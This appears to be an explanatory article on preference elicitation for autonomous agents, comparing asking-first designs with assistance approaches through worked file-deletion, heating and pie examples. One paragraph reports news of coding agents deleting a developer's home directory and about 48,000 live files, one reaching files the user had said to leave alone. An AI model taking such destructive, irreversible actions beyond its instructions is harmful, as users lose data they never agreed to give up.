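# Asking about preferences first and acting later: can an autonomous agent keep the two apart?

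## What it means to ask first and act later

Preference elicitation means asking a person what they want so that a computer system can make or recommend decisions for them. Researchers have studied it for uses as different as online shopping and medical advice. The classic systems asked questions until the answers were good enough, and only then recommended or decided something. This order is harder to maintain with an autonomous agent, a program that carries out actions itself, often many in a row. Halfway through a job, the agent may reach a choice that nobody asked the person about, and by then it may already have changed things that the answer would have protected.

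### Utility, and a folder of old files

A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is for the person the agent serves. Because a decision can often lead to several outcomes, the agent compares decisions by multiplying each possible outcome's score by its probability and adding up the results. This sum is the decision's expected utility, and the standard rule in decision theory is to choose the decision with the highest expected utility.

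That advice assumes the agent knows the scores, and it rarely does. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked on advice for pregnant women about prenatal tests, which carry a risk of miscarriage. Clinics commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35. In the paper's model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, so a single recommendation would rarely suit everyone. The paper therefore treats utility as a random variable. The system starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions a new patient might have, perhaps estimated from earlier patients, and narrows it down as she answers questions. Utility uncertainty means a probability distribution over which utility function is the person's true one.

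Suppose an agent tidying a user's disk finds a folder of old files. Deleting them is worth +10 if the user does not care about them and −90 if the user does. Leaving them alone is worth 0 either way. The agent puts the probability p that the user cares at 5%. It knows the command will remove the files, so it is uncertain only about which of two utility functions the user has.

Deleting without asking then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. That beats 0, so an agent that cannot ask should delete, even though one user in twenty will lose something they wanted.

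Now suppose the agent asks first, asking loses no utility, and the answer is always correct. Nineteen times in twenty the user does not care about the files, so the agent deletes them and gets +10. Otherwise it leaves them and gets 0. The expected utility is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is 4.5 more than the 5 it expects without asking. This gain is the value of information, meaning how much better the agent expects to decide with an answer than without one. Chajewska and her co-authors measured their own questions this way.

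The same calculation works for any p. When p is below 10%, an agent that cannot ask deletes the files, so an answer avoids an expected loss of 90p. When p is above 10%, it leaves them, so an answer adds an expected gain of 10(1 − p). The value of a perfect answer is therefore the smaller of 90p and 10(1 − p).

| Chance p that the user cares | Best choice without asking | Expected utility without asking | Expected utility with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
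|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Delete | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | Delete | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | Either | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 20% | Leave | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | Leave | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | Leave | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of asking peaks at 10%, where deleting and leaving are equally good. At 50%, the agent is most unsure what the user wants, but it can still choose easily because the possible loss from deleting is nine times the possible gain.

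Questions also take at least some of the user's time and patience. If an interruption counts as a loss of 1, asking is worthwhile when p is between about 1.1% and 90%. Outside that range, the agent does better to act on its guess. Elicitation systems' rules for when to stop asking developed from comparisons like this one.

### Decisions that follow one another

Unlike deleting a folder, heating a house takes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The total of these scores serves as the utility of the whole course of action. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and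 Cooling Systems*, use an MDP for a home heating controller. The next indoor temperature depends on the current indoor and outdoor temperatures and on what the controller does, and the reward reflects the resident's comfort and the price of electricity.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the expected total reward, usually discounted for delay, so the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Solving a Markov decision process (MDP) means finding the policy with the highest value.

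An agent in an MDP observes which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the agent acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be. It updates this belief by the rules of probability after every observation. The hidden part is often physical, such as a robot's position in a building. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) treated the user's utility function as the hidden part. At each step, his system can either ask the user a question, which carries a penalty and may get a mistaken answer, or make a decision.

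The file example is close to the smallest POMDP of this sort. The hidden state is whether the user cares, the actions are to ask, to delete and to leave, and the belief is the single number p. A perfect answer moves p to 0 or 1, while a fallible one moves it less far. Several of Boutilier's test problems have answers that are wrong 3% of the time. At that rate, "I don't care" lowers p from 5% to about 0.16%, but "I do care" raises it only to 63%, because few users care. The agent still deletes after the first reply and holds back after the second. Its expected utility is 9.08, so the fallible answer is worth 4.08, compared with 4.5 for the perfect one.

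All these sums average over people with different utility functions, so they need a common scale. Ten points must mean the same amount to a user who cares about the files as to one who does not. Boutilier concedes in a footnote that this requires extra assumptions, and suggests that readers troubled by it think in terms of money instead. The payoffs in the file example can reasonably be read as dollars.

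### The two phases

In an elicitation phase, the agent only gathers information about preferences and changes nothing else. In an acting phase, it uses what it has learned to change the world and asks no more questions. An agent keeps the two strictly separate if it goes through a single elicitation phase followed by a single acting phase.

The first definition is fairly demanding. An agent that looks up when the user last opened the old folder is still in the elicitation phase, because looking changes nothing. If it moves the folder to see whether the user protests, it has left that phase, no matter how much it learns from doing so.

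Boutilier's model meets both definitions by construction. A query yields information without changing the underlying state, and every decision is terminal, so no question can follow it. Each query can still depend on the answers so far, and the system can stop asking early. Chajewska and her co-authors went further and argued that analysing the decision and eliciting utilities should be two parts of one process. Their program recalculated the best strategy after every answer, but the patient heard a recommendation only at the end, so every question still came before the decision.

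Perrault and Boutilier describe elicitation and control as "separable" in earlier work by Regan and Boutilier. The system first queries the user until it knows enough about the reward to solve the MDP approximately, then carries out the resulting policy, which may take thousands of steps. During that time it keeps observing the state of the world, such as the temperature of the house, but asks no more questions about the user's preferences.

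Perrault and Boutilier's own controller alternates between asking and acting indefinitely. In each round, it may put zero or more queries to the resident, and then it takes one action. They chose this design because people find it easier to judge a temperature they are feeling, or have just felt, than one they must imagine. Asking everything first is a special case in which the agent uses up all its queries in the first round. Asking and acting remain distinct even when they alternate, because Perrault and Boutilier assume for simplicity that actions reveal nothing about the reward, so the controller learns what the resident wants only from answers. On the user's disk, an alternating agent would ask about the photographs, tidy them, ask about the tax records, and so on.

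Assistance drops even that distinction between moves. In this design, one policy both learns the person's objective and acts on it, treating the objective as a hidden fact. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formulates it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the reward set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls the same set-up "assistance games". The robot can learn from anything the human does, including how the human responds to the robot. An agent of this type might archive the doubtful folder, which already does part of the tidying, and treat a week without complaint as evidence that the user does not care. A move that teaches the other side a lot may be a poor way to get the job done, and *Provably Optimal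 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats this tension as central to the problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version of their game in which a "learning phase" comes before a "deployment phase", but the learning phase does not count as elicitation in the sense used here, because the human and the robot take turns acting in it. In their toy example, the human makes two items, some mix of paperclips and staples. The robot infers from the mix which of the two the human prefers, then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human's two items add to the human's stock, so the learning has already changed the world a little.

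An agent can ask first and act later even if a single policy governs both. In Boutilier's system, the same rule picks the next query or the final decision, and the questions come first because a decision ends the process. If the agent carries on after its first action and can learn about the person from its actions, the two phases no longer follow from the model, and a designer who wants them has to impose them.

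### Why the order matters more for an agent than for an adviser

Many elicitation systems only gave advice. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski deliberately limit their assistant to this role and keep the person as the main decision maker. Because the person can ignore a recommendation, a wrong guess about their preferences need not cause harm. Suppose the tidying program may only propose deletion, and a user who cares about the files notices and refuses four times in five. The expected loss falls from 4.5 to 0.9, and so does the value of asking beforehand. If the user always noticed, asking beforehand would be worth nothing, because the proposal would already serve as the question. An agent that deletes the files itself gives the user no chance to refuse, so avoiding the full expected loss of 4.5 depends on asking before it acts.

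The adviser's advantage depends on the person being able to spot a bad recommendation. That is easy when the recommendation concerns a folder of old files, but much harder for a patient in the prenatal study, whose decision model had 108 outcomes. She may know exactly how she feels about a miscarriage and still be unable to tell that the recommended test was based on a wrong guess about her feelings. The adviser then has less of an advantage over the agent, though the patient can still take time over the advice or seek another opinion.

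An agent may act too quickly for its user to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who noticed the deletion under way but stopped it too late, though he later recovered most of his data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on one user's since-deleted Reddit post, a coding agent removed about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. Neither agent had misjudged its user's preferences. The first reused a variable name in a test script, and the second followed folder links into files that the user had told it to leave alone, so asking what the user wanted would probably not have saved the files in either case. The same speed matters in the file example, where a user who would certainly have refused permission to delete may find out only after the files are gone.

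## How decision-analytic assistants chose their questions and when they stopped

People rarely know their own utilities as numbers. A user may be sure that losing the old files would be worse than keeping a cluttered disk, but not know whether it would be nine times worse. Decision analysts therefore ask people to choose between options, and the elicitation systems of the 2000s adopted the analysts' usual question.

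### The standard gamble

A standard gamble asks a person to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in the problem. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the gamble gives the best with probability λ and otherwise the worst, its expected utility is λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 0 = λ. Someone who finds the two options equally attractive therefore gives the certain outcome a utility of λ. In a medical version that Chajewska and colleagues describe, the interviewer asks the patient to imagine having a condition that limits their activities, and whether they would take a pill that cures it with some probability but otherwise causes a painless death.

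In the disk example, the best outcome is a tidy disk with no wanted files deleted (+10), and the worst is a tidy disk with wanted files deleted (−90). Leaving the folder alone scores 0, which is nine tenths of the way up that range, so its utility on the new scale is 0.9. A user with these preferences would accept the gamble at λ = 95% and refuse it at 80%. Deleting without asking is also a gamble, with probability 1 − p of the best outcome, which is why the agent's best choice changed at p = 10% in the earlier table.

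Traditional interviewers repeat the question with different values of λ until the person's choice flips. According to Chajewska and colleagues, the result depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values, and people make most of their mistakes close to the flip. A single answer gives less information but is easier to trust. If the person takes the certain outcome, its utility is above λ, and if they take the gamble, its utility is at or below λ. The systems described here collect these bounds and do not search for the exact flipping point.

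### Asking the question with the highest value

Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prenatal program's starting distribution from women whom an earlier study had interviewed. The program then repeated four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. Expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, so the program can simply use each outcome's average utility.
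2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. The program draws many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current strategy falls short of it. If the average is below a preset threshold, the program stops and recommends the current strategy.
3. Otherwise, work out the value of information of each possible standard gamble, averaging over its two possible answers, and ask the question with the highest value.
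4. Update the distribution on the answer and go back to the first step.

Since λ can take any value between 0 and 1, step 3 has infinitely many questions to compare. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable λ for an outcome always lies at a point where two strategies tie. The program therefore only needs to check a short list of values.

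They tested the program on 51 recorded utility functions, estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and treating the rest as new patients. With a looser threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. A tighter threshold raised this to between 5.9 and 9.0, and the longest interviews had 16 questions under either threshold. The average loss after the last question, on the scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the tighter one. The program usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask too many questions.

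These are few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. But the largest single loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best and the worst outcome. A program that stops when the average loss is low can still give an unusual patient bad advice.

### Minimax regret

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, put a limit on the loss for every user, including the unusual ones. Their system makes its decisions without a probability distribution. It keeps only the set C of utility functions that are consistent with the answers so far, and it compares decisions by regret, which is how much better the person would have done with the decision that was best for them:

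Regret of decision d under utility function u: R(d, u) = max over d′ of EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)

Maximum regret of d: MR(d, C) = max over u in C of R(d, u)

Minimax regret: MMR(C) = min over d of MR(d, C)

Here EU(d, u) is the expected utility of decision d under u. The system picks the decision with the smallest maximum regret and keeps asking until that regret is acceptably low. Before any question, the file example looks like this:

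| Decision | Regret if the user does not care | Regret if the user cares | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Leaving the folder alone gives the minimax regret, which is 10. An agent that follows minimax regret and cannot ask therefore leaves the files in place whatever the probability p, even at p = 1%, where deleting has an expected utility of 9.

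Critics have called the criterion too cautious for this reason. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, reply that the caution matters little once the system can ask questions, because a modest number of answers usually brings the maximum regret close to zero. They also doubt that designers can build good probability distributions over something as complicated as a utility function. Upper and lower bounds are easier to obtain. They report that clients of automated procurement systems wanted a guarantee that they were not missing out on savings, which a low average loss does not provide.

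The choice of question matters as much here as it did for the prenatal program. Suppose the user would miss the files by some amount v between 0 and 100, so that deleting the folder is worth 10 − v. Asking whether v is above 10 settles the decision whatever the user replies, because deleting and leaving tie at that point. After a yes, the agent doesn't know whether v is 11 or 99, but it doesn't need to. Asking whether v is above 50 is the more obvious question, but after a no, v could still be anything from 0 to 50, and leaving the folder would have a maximum regret of 10, the same as before the question.

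Wang and Boutilier ran into the same difficulty when they compared rules for picking questions. One rule chose the question whose less helpful answer reduced regret the most. It stopped making progress after at most five questions because every remaining question had at least one answer that brought no immediate improvement. A better rule weighted the improvement from each answer by how likely that answer was. In 40 simulated runs of an auction problem with 27 possible decisions, this rule brought the guaranteed maximum loss below 10% on average within 20 questions. The actual loss was already below 10% after five, so much of the questioning went into proving that a decision was good after the system had found it. The second rule uses a probability distribution only to pick questions, so if the distribution is wrong, the user answers more questions than necessary but the guarantee still holds.

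The larger problems in the 2006 work came from car rental and real estate. One strategy always asked about the utility parameter with the widest gap between its bounds. Although it had a mathematical guarantee on how fast regret would fall, it performed poorly because it asked many questions about combinations of features that no available product had. A strategy that asked only about the current recommendation and its strongest alternative did much better. In the rental problem, with 150 utility parameters, it cut the worst-case loss from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions. In the real-estate problem, it cut that loss from 40% to under 5% after about 120. Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, though Boutilier and colleagues consider such numbers reasonable for high-stakes purchases. The simulated users answered every question accurately, and the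 study did not address inconsistent answers, the effects of wording, or the possibility that people work out their preferences while answering.

### Asking about rewards before a long course of action

A Markov decision process needs a reward for every action in every state, far more than anyone would want to specify. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended minimax regret to this case. They describe a policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If f lists these frequencies and r lists the rewards, the policy's value is the sum of their products, r · f. Its regret under r is max over g of (r · g − r · f), where g ranges over the frequency lists of all the policies the agent could have followed. The worst case has to be a single reward function that applies throughout the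 run. If it could change at every step, it would represent a person whose preferences kept changing, and the calculated regret would be too high.

The system asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b, which an interviewer can rephrase as a standard gamble. It never needs to ask about many rewards, because rough bounds and the known chances of moving between states may already show that one part of the state space is worse than another, whatever the exact rewards are. Regan and Boutilier leave open a harder problem: people may confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are. A resident might rate a cold house with the heating on quite highly because it will soon be warm, and the planner would then count the warmth twice.

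In *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, Benabbou and Perny's program asked about preferences while it was still working out the plan, and the answers let it discard parts of a decision tree early. On random trees with 12 levels and their stricter tolerance, it took about 1.2 seconds and asked 22 questions on average. A program that computed every plan that might be best before asking anything needed 12 questions but took 35 minutes. Both programs completed the plan before anyone carried out its first step, so all the questions still came before any action.

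### When no single question is worth asking

The prenatal program valued each question as if it were the last one. Boutilier replaced this with a calculation that looks ahead. In his POMDP, the value of a belief P about the user's utility function is

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ) ] }

The first term is the value of making the best decision d now. The second is the value of asking the best question q, which is the average of V(Pᵣ) over the possible responses r, discounted by γ, minus the question's cost c(q). Pᵣ is the belief after response r. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes whatever later questions could add. A program that looks only one question ahead replaces V(Pᵣ) with the value of the best immediate decision.

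Boutilier built a small problem in which this is decisive. Six outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and values the other four at about 0.05. The system knows this but not which pair the user likes, and it considers all six neighbouring pairs equally likely. For each pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision always produces a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

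Without any information, betting on a pair has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe decision, with a utility of 0.75, is best. Suppose the system asks about outcome 1 and learns that the user likes it. The pair must then be either 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. Betting on 1 and 2 gives 0.95 if that is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, which is still less than the safe decision gives. If the user dislikes outcome 1, four pairs remain and the best bet has an expected utility of only 0.5. Because the system takes the safe decision after either answer, the question has no value by itself, and neither does any other single question. A program that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing and takes the safe decision.

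Yet after learning that the user likes outcome 1, the system needs only one more answer, about outcome 2, to identify the pair and get 0.95. With perfect answers, two or three questions always suffice. Boutilier deducted 0.02 per question, so the questions reduce the result by about 0.05 on average, to roughly 0.90.

Looking more than one question ahead requires much more computation, so both the prenatal program and the regret-based systems looked only one question ahead. Boutilier had to approximate the value function V. His program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked about an outcome again when it already had enough information to decide.

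### When to stop asking about the files

For the file example, the value equation is short. If an answer is always correct, a question costs 1, and there is no discounting, then

V(p) = max { 10 − 100p, 0, 9 − 10p }

for deleting, leaving and asking, in that order. Asking beats deleting when 9 − 10p is greater than 10 − 100p, which gives the earlier limit of about 1.1%, or exactly 1/90. Once p is below it, the agent stops asking and deletes. It does so knowing that up to one user in 90 would have objected, because a question would cost everyone more than it saves those few. If losing wanted files were ten times as bad, the limit would fall to 1/900. The rule also takes the agent's own estimate of p at face value. An agent that wrongly starts at 1% never asks at all.

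If the user's answers can be wrong, the agent may need to ask more than once. With the 3% error rate used earlier and p starting at 5%, an "I do care" raises p to only 63%. Leaving the files alone is then worth 0, while asking again is worth about 2.1 after subtracting the penalty for asking, because the first reply may have been a slip. If the user confirms, p rises to 98% and the agent leaves the folder alone. If the user says the opposite, p returns to 5% and the agent asks a third time. The agent now deletes without asking when p is below about 1.2%, a slightly higher limit than before, because a less reliable answer is less useful. These calculations assume that the user's slips are independent. Someone who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again, so a second question adds little.

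### A recent use of targeted questions

Robots now choose questions in a similar way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns a task from demonstrations, then shows the person pairs of possible movements and asks which they prefer. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that assumes the demonstrations accurately reflect the person's preferences infers that distance from people hardly matters, and then has to use its first questions to correct that error.

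The researchers had the robot estimate which features the person had taught well, which they had neglected and which were irrelevant. The robot kept what it had learned about the well-taught features, discarded its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumed that the irrelevant ones had almost no weight. Its usual rule for picking questions then led it to ask about the neglected features. In simulation, it did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. In a study with 12 participants, starting from the corrected estimates helped again, and so did telling people which feature to concentrate on. That study did not test whether the robot could identify neglected features itself, because the researchers gave it the correct list. In simulation, mistakes in classifying features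 sometimes gave the robot a worse starting point.

The rule picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the reward, but as the file example showed, that question may not improve the decision most. Merker and colleagues also showed participants the movements in simulation, because it would be unsafe for a real arm to carry out arbitrary movements. Asking a question through a physical demonstration could do damage before the person answers.

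### The premises behind asking first

In Boutilier's model, the system has nothing to gain by saving a question for later. A question can only help before the decision, and waiting makes the answer neither better nor cheaper. Five premises lead to this result:

- Questions change nothing except what the system believes about the user.
- Every decision ends the process. The system cannot observe the result or try something else, so it never has to consider whether a decision can be undone.
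- The system knows its options and their effects. It has a fixed list of decisions and the correct probability of each outcome, and is uncertain only about the user's utility function.
- The user's utility function stays the same throughout. Neither the questions nor the passage of time can change it, and Boutilier leaves changing preferences to future work.
- Answers are equally good whenever the system asks. Each type of question has a fixed error rate and a fixed cost, so a user judges an imagined situation as reliably as one they are in.

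Regan and Boutilier drop the assumption that the task ends after one decision, since their policies run for many steps. They can still put all the questions first because their system can ask about any action in any state, even one it has never visited. They point out that a system that learned about rewards only in its current state would have to act to find out about rewards in other states.

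## What is lost when every question comes before every action

The user of Regan and Boutilier's system may never have been in some of the states it asks about. Someone who moves to Texas in January can say how warm they want the house today, but can only guess how warm they will want it in August. Asking every question first therefore has a drawback that the earlier models left out.

### Answers that depend on experience

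Comparing two homes from a description is much harder than judging one after stepping inside. Perrault and Boutilier use this example to illustrate the problem they built their heating controller around. They cite a survey that found buyers visit ten homes on average over five months, and 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside.

Their controller asks how large a saving on electricity would make a small change in temperature acceptable. The answer gives the difference in reward between two states, in dollars. The controller needs only these differences, because adding the same amount to the reward of every state does not change which policy is best.

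In their model, both the error in an answer and the cost of a question depend on where the user has been. For the simulated users, the size of the error was

σ = 0.05 + 0.05 × [ d(x, y) + min over past states z of 1.01ᵏ × (d(x, z) + d(y, z)) ]

Here d measures how far apart two states are in features such as temperature and time, and k is the number of hours since the user was in z. Answers are therefore most accurate when x and y are similar and the user was recently in a state close to both. The factor 1.01ᵏ doubles the effective distance of a remembered state after about 70 hours. The burden of a question follows the same pattern, with an added penalty when x and y are so alike that the user can hardly tell them apart.

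Asking and acting depend on each other because the controller's actions determine which states the user experiences, and so which questions take little effort to answer, while the answers determine what the controller should do next.

Perrault and Boutilier give an extreme example of how much this can matter. One of roughly n states gives the user a reward of x per step, and the others give nothing. The agent cannot tell which state is the good one, because only the user feels the reward. One free and perfectly accurate question would identify it, but the agent can ask only in a special state, and reaching that state incurs a penalty of y. With discount factor γ, an agent that never asks expects a total of x / (n(1 − γ)). One that goes to the special state, asks, and then moves to the good state and stays there expects x/n − γy + γ²x / (1 − γ). With n = 100, x = 100, y = 50 and γ = 0.9, these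 totals are 10 and 766, and larger numbers can make the gap arbitrarily large.

The example compares asking with never asking, so it does not measure what is lost by asking every question first. An agent that had to ask before its first move would usually start in the wrong place and do no better than one that never asks. But with just one move before its elicitation phase, it could ask its question, go to the good state and never ask again.

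### A thousand hours of heating

The heating experiment comes closer to testing what happens when an agent asks early. Each run combined a randomly generated user and house with 1,000 consecutive hours of weather data and electricity prices from Austin, Texas. The user's ideal indoor temperature started from a base between 18 and 22°C and shifted up to 40% of the way towards the outdoor temperature. The controller had ten heating and cooling actions and full information except for the user's reward function. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the reward of unfamiliar states from answers about similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

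Every hour, the controller considered one question, which compared a likely result of its best action with a likely result of its second-best. Perrault and Boutilier varied the rule for whether to ask it:

| Rule | Average total reward ($) | Average discounted reward ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every hour | 663.9 | 48.0 |
| Ask every hour until 200 questions are used up | 861.0 | 55.0 |
| Ask when the question is worth more than it costs | 892.1 | 64.6 |
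| Never ask, and leave heating and cooling off | 514.2 | 57.3 |
| Know the user's reward function from the start | 1,248.4 | 124.6 |

The capped rule represents the traditional approach of asking many questions at the start and then relying on the answers. In discounted terms, it did slightly worse than leaving the system off. The selective rule earned about 17% more than the capped rule according to the paper's table, though the figure in its text is 19%.

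Without discounting, the selective rule's advantage shrinks to under 4%. The simulated users discounted rewards by 1% an hour, so an hour of comfort a week away counted for only about 18% as much as an hour of comfort now. Such a steep rate counts heavily against early questions, because their burden is immediate and much of their benefit comes later. Residents who cared nearly as much about next week as about today would lose less from early questions.

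The two rules also differed in which questions they asked, not only in when they asked them. The selective controller asked about 180 questions, each of which had passed a test of its value, while the capped controller asked whatever came up until it had used all 200. The selective controller's questions cost $0.32 each on average, compared with $0.35 for the controller that asked every hour. Perrault and Boutilier conclude that the selective controller's advantage came largely from asking more valuable questions, not cheaper ones. Waiting until the user has the relevant experience therefore contributed little to the result. The experiment also could not show that real people answer better about recent experiences, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulated users.

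None of the controllers had a separate phase just for asking questions, either. The capped controller asked at most one question an hour and ran the heating in between. A controller that asked all 200 questions in the first hour could have used every answer from the start, but the questions would have been harder to answer and the answers less accurate, because the user would not yet have felt most of the conditions they were asked about.

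A second experiment tested the effect of changing conditions by running for 500 hours in winter, 500 in summer, and then the same 500 winter hours again. The seasons differed by about 15°C on average, and the cap rose to 250 questions. When summer arrived, the value of every learned policy fell by around 17%. The users' reward functions had not changed, but parts of them that the controllers had learned little about now mattered in the hot weather. The capped controller had already used all its questions in winter, and it did badly for the rest of the summer. The selective controller asked more often after the change. It did not do so again when winter returned, because it already had a good model of the user's winter preferences.

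A designer could respond by asking about summer in the first round of questions, but the user would then have to describe in January how a house feels in July.

### People who are still finding out what they like

People can also learn their preferences from experience. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they prefer. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards vary randomly around averages the player doesn't know at first. A retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, describes the paper's set-up as probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is learning about their own rewards.

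Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people choose what they like best, apart from occasional slips. But people who are still learning what they like may choose things to try them out. Someone who orders the fish on Monday and the lamb on Tuesday may be comparing the two, in which case an agent that concludes they like variety would be wrong.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can infer, without asking, about someone who is still learning what they like. Their example is a system that recommends films to a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then keep up with the viewer by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. In the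 simplest version, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most one unit more than the viewer's own loss from learning.

However, the observer cannot work out how much better the best option is. For any method of estimating rewards, there is some viewer for whom the average error never shrinks, no matter how long the observer watches. A viewer who has settled on thrillers shows that they like thrillers most, but they might like comedies almost as much or far less.

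The researchers obtained a better guarantee by assuming that the viewer sometimes picks less attractive options, and that how often depends on how good each option seems. The share of comedies the viewer picks then shows how comedies compare with thrillers. The guarantee requires the viewer to make such choices at a steady, known rate. An observer that gets the rate wrong will also misjudge how strong the preferences are.

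A heating controller has to weigh comfort against the price of electricity, so it needs to know how strong the resident's preferences are. Watching the resident may never reveal this, so questions remain useful. But a resident who is still learning may not know the answer on the first day. Boutilier assumes a fixed error rate, which leaves out both this reason for waiting and the one Perrault and Boutilier modelled.

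### Plans that depend on a later answer

Even if people could answer every question equally well at any time, an agent could do worse by asking them all first. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance, where a single policy both learns and acts, with reward learning, where one module infers the person's reward function and another acts on it. The retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a very ambitious version of reward learning that people once considered as a way to make AI safe. It would have inferred human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then trained an AI to maximise the inferred values.

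Shah explained the case for assistance on the podcast TalkRL. His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three use the same crust. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A reward-learning robot cannot make this plan, because the question comes in the middle of the work.

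Some invented numbers show the size of the loss. Suppose Alice gets home an hour before dinner, the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking take another. The right pie at dinner time is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 1, and a delay of an hour costs 3. If the three fillings are equally likely, the robot's options are worth:

- 4 if it guesses a filling and finishes before dinner.
- 7 if it waits for Alice, asks, and only then starts work, so that dinner is an hour late.
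- 10 if it makes the crust first and asks when she gets home.

The robot can safely start on the crust here because it will need one whatever Alice answers. If she might also have asked for soup, starting early would risk wasting an hour's work and some flour.

The second benefit Shah describes is that an assistive agent can avoid questions that will probably never matter. A household robot trying to learn all of Alice's reward function might sensibly ask when she likes to eat dinner, but it might also ask what colour she would paint her house or where she would hide if Martians landed. All these questions concern her preferences, and the robot can't tell which are worth asking until it knows what is likely to happen.

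Some systems that ask first already deal with part of this problem. Regan and Boutilier's program used its model of the task to avoid asking about rewards that could not affect the best policy. But such a program cannot wait to see which situations arise. An agent might face a hundred situations like the old folder, each with a 2% chance of coming up. In each one, an answer would add 4.5 in value and asking would subtract 1. Asking about all of them in advance subtracts 100 and adds only 9 on average, so an agent with a single elicitation phase should ask about none. An agent that asks only when a situation comes up will ask about two questions on average, for an average net gain of 7, as long as the user is there to answer.

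The third benefit is that an agent can learn from a person's behaviour while helping them. Shah's kitchen robot begins with something obvious, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning robot could learn the same thing by watching someone bake from start to finish, but it could help only the next time.

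### Why taking turns does not solve the problem

On TalkRL, Shah also explained that reward learning is mathematically equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, which the paper calls "two-phase communicative assistance". In the first phase, which roughly corresponds to elicitation, the robot forms a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In the second, which roughly corresponds to acting, it maximises the expected reward under that distribution. "Communicative" roughly means that the first phase serves to exchange information about the reward.

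Every policy that keeps the phases apart is therefore also a possible assistance policy, so the best assistance policy must do at least as well in expectation if the agent's model is right and the agent can find that policy. It does better in the pie, Martian and kitchen cases. In Boutilier's system, where nothing follows the first decision, the two designs do equally well.

The restriction matters because an agent that maximises expected reward and can learn nothing more can replace each unknown reward with its average, much as the prenatal program did with utilities, and plan as if the averages were the true rewards. Perrault and Boutilier prove this for any Markov decision process with an uncertain reward function in the supplement to *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous HVAC Systems*. In the acting phase, such an agent therefore has no reason to leave a choice open for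 the person.

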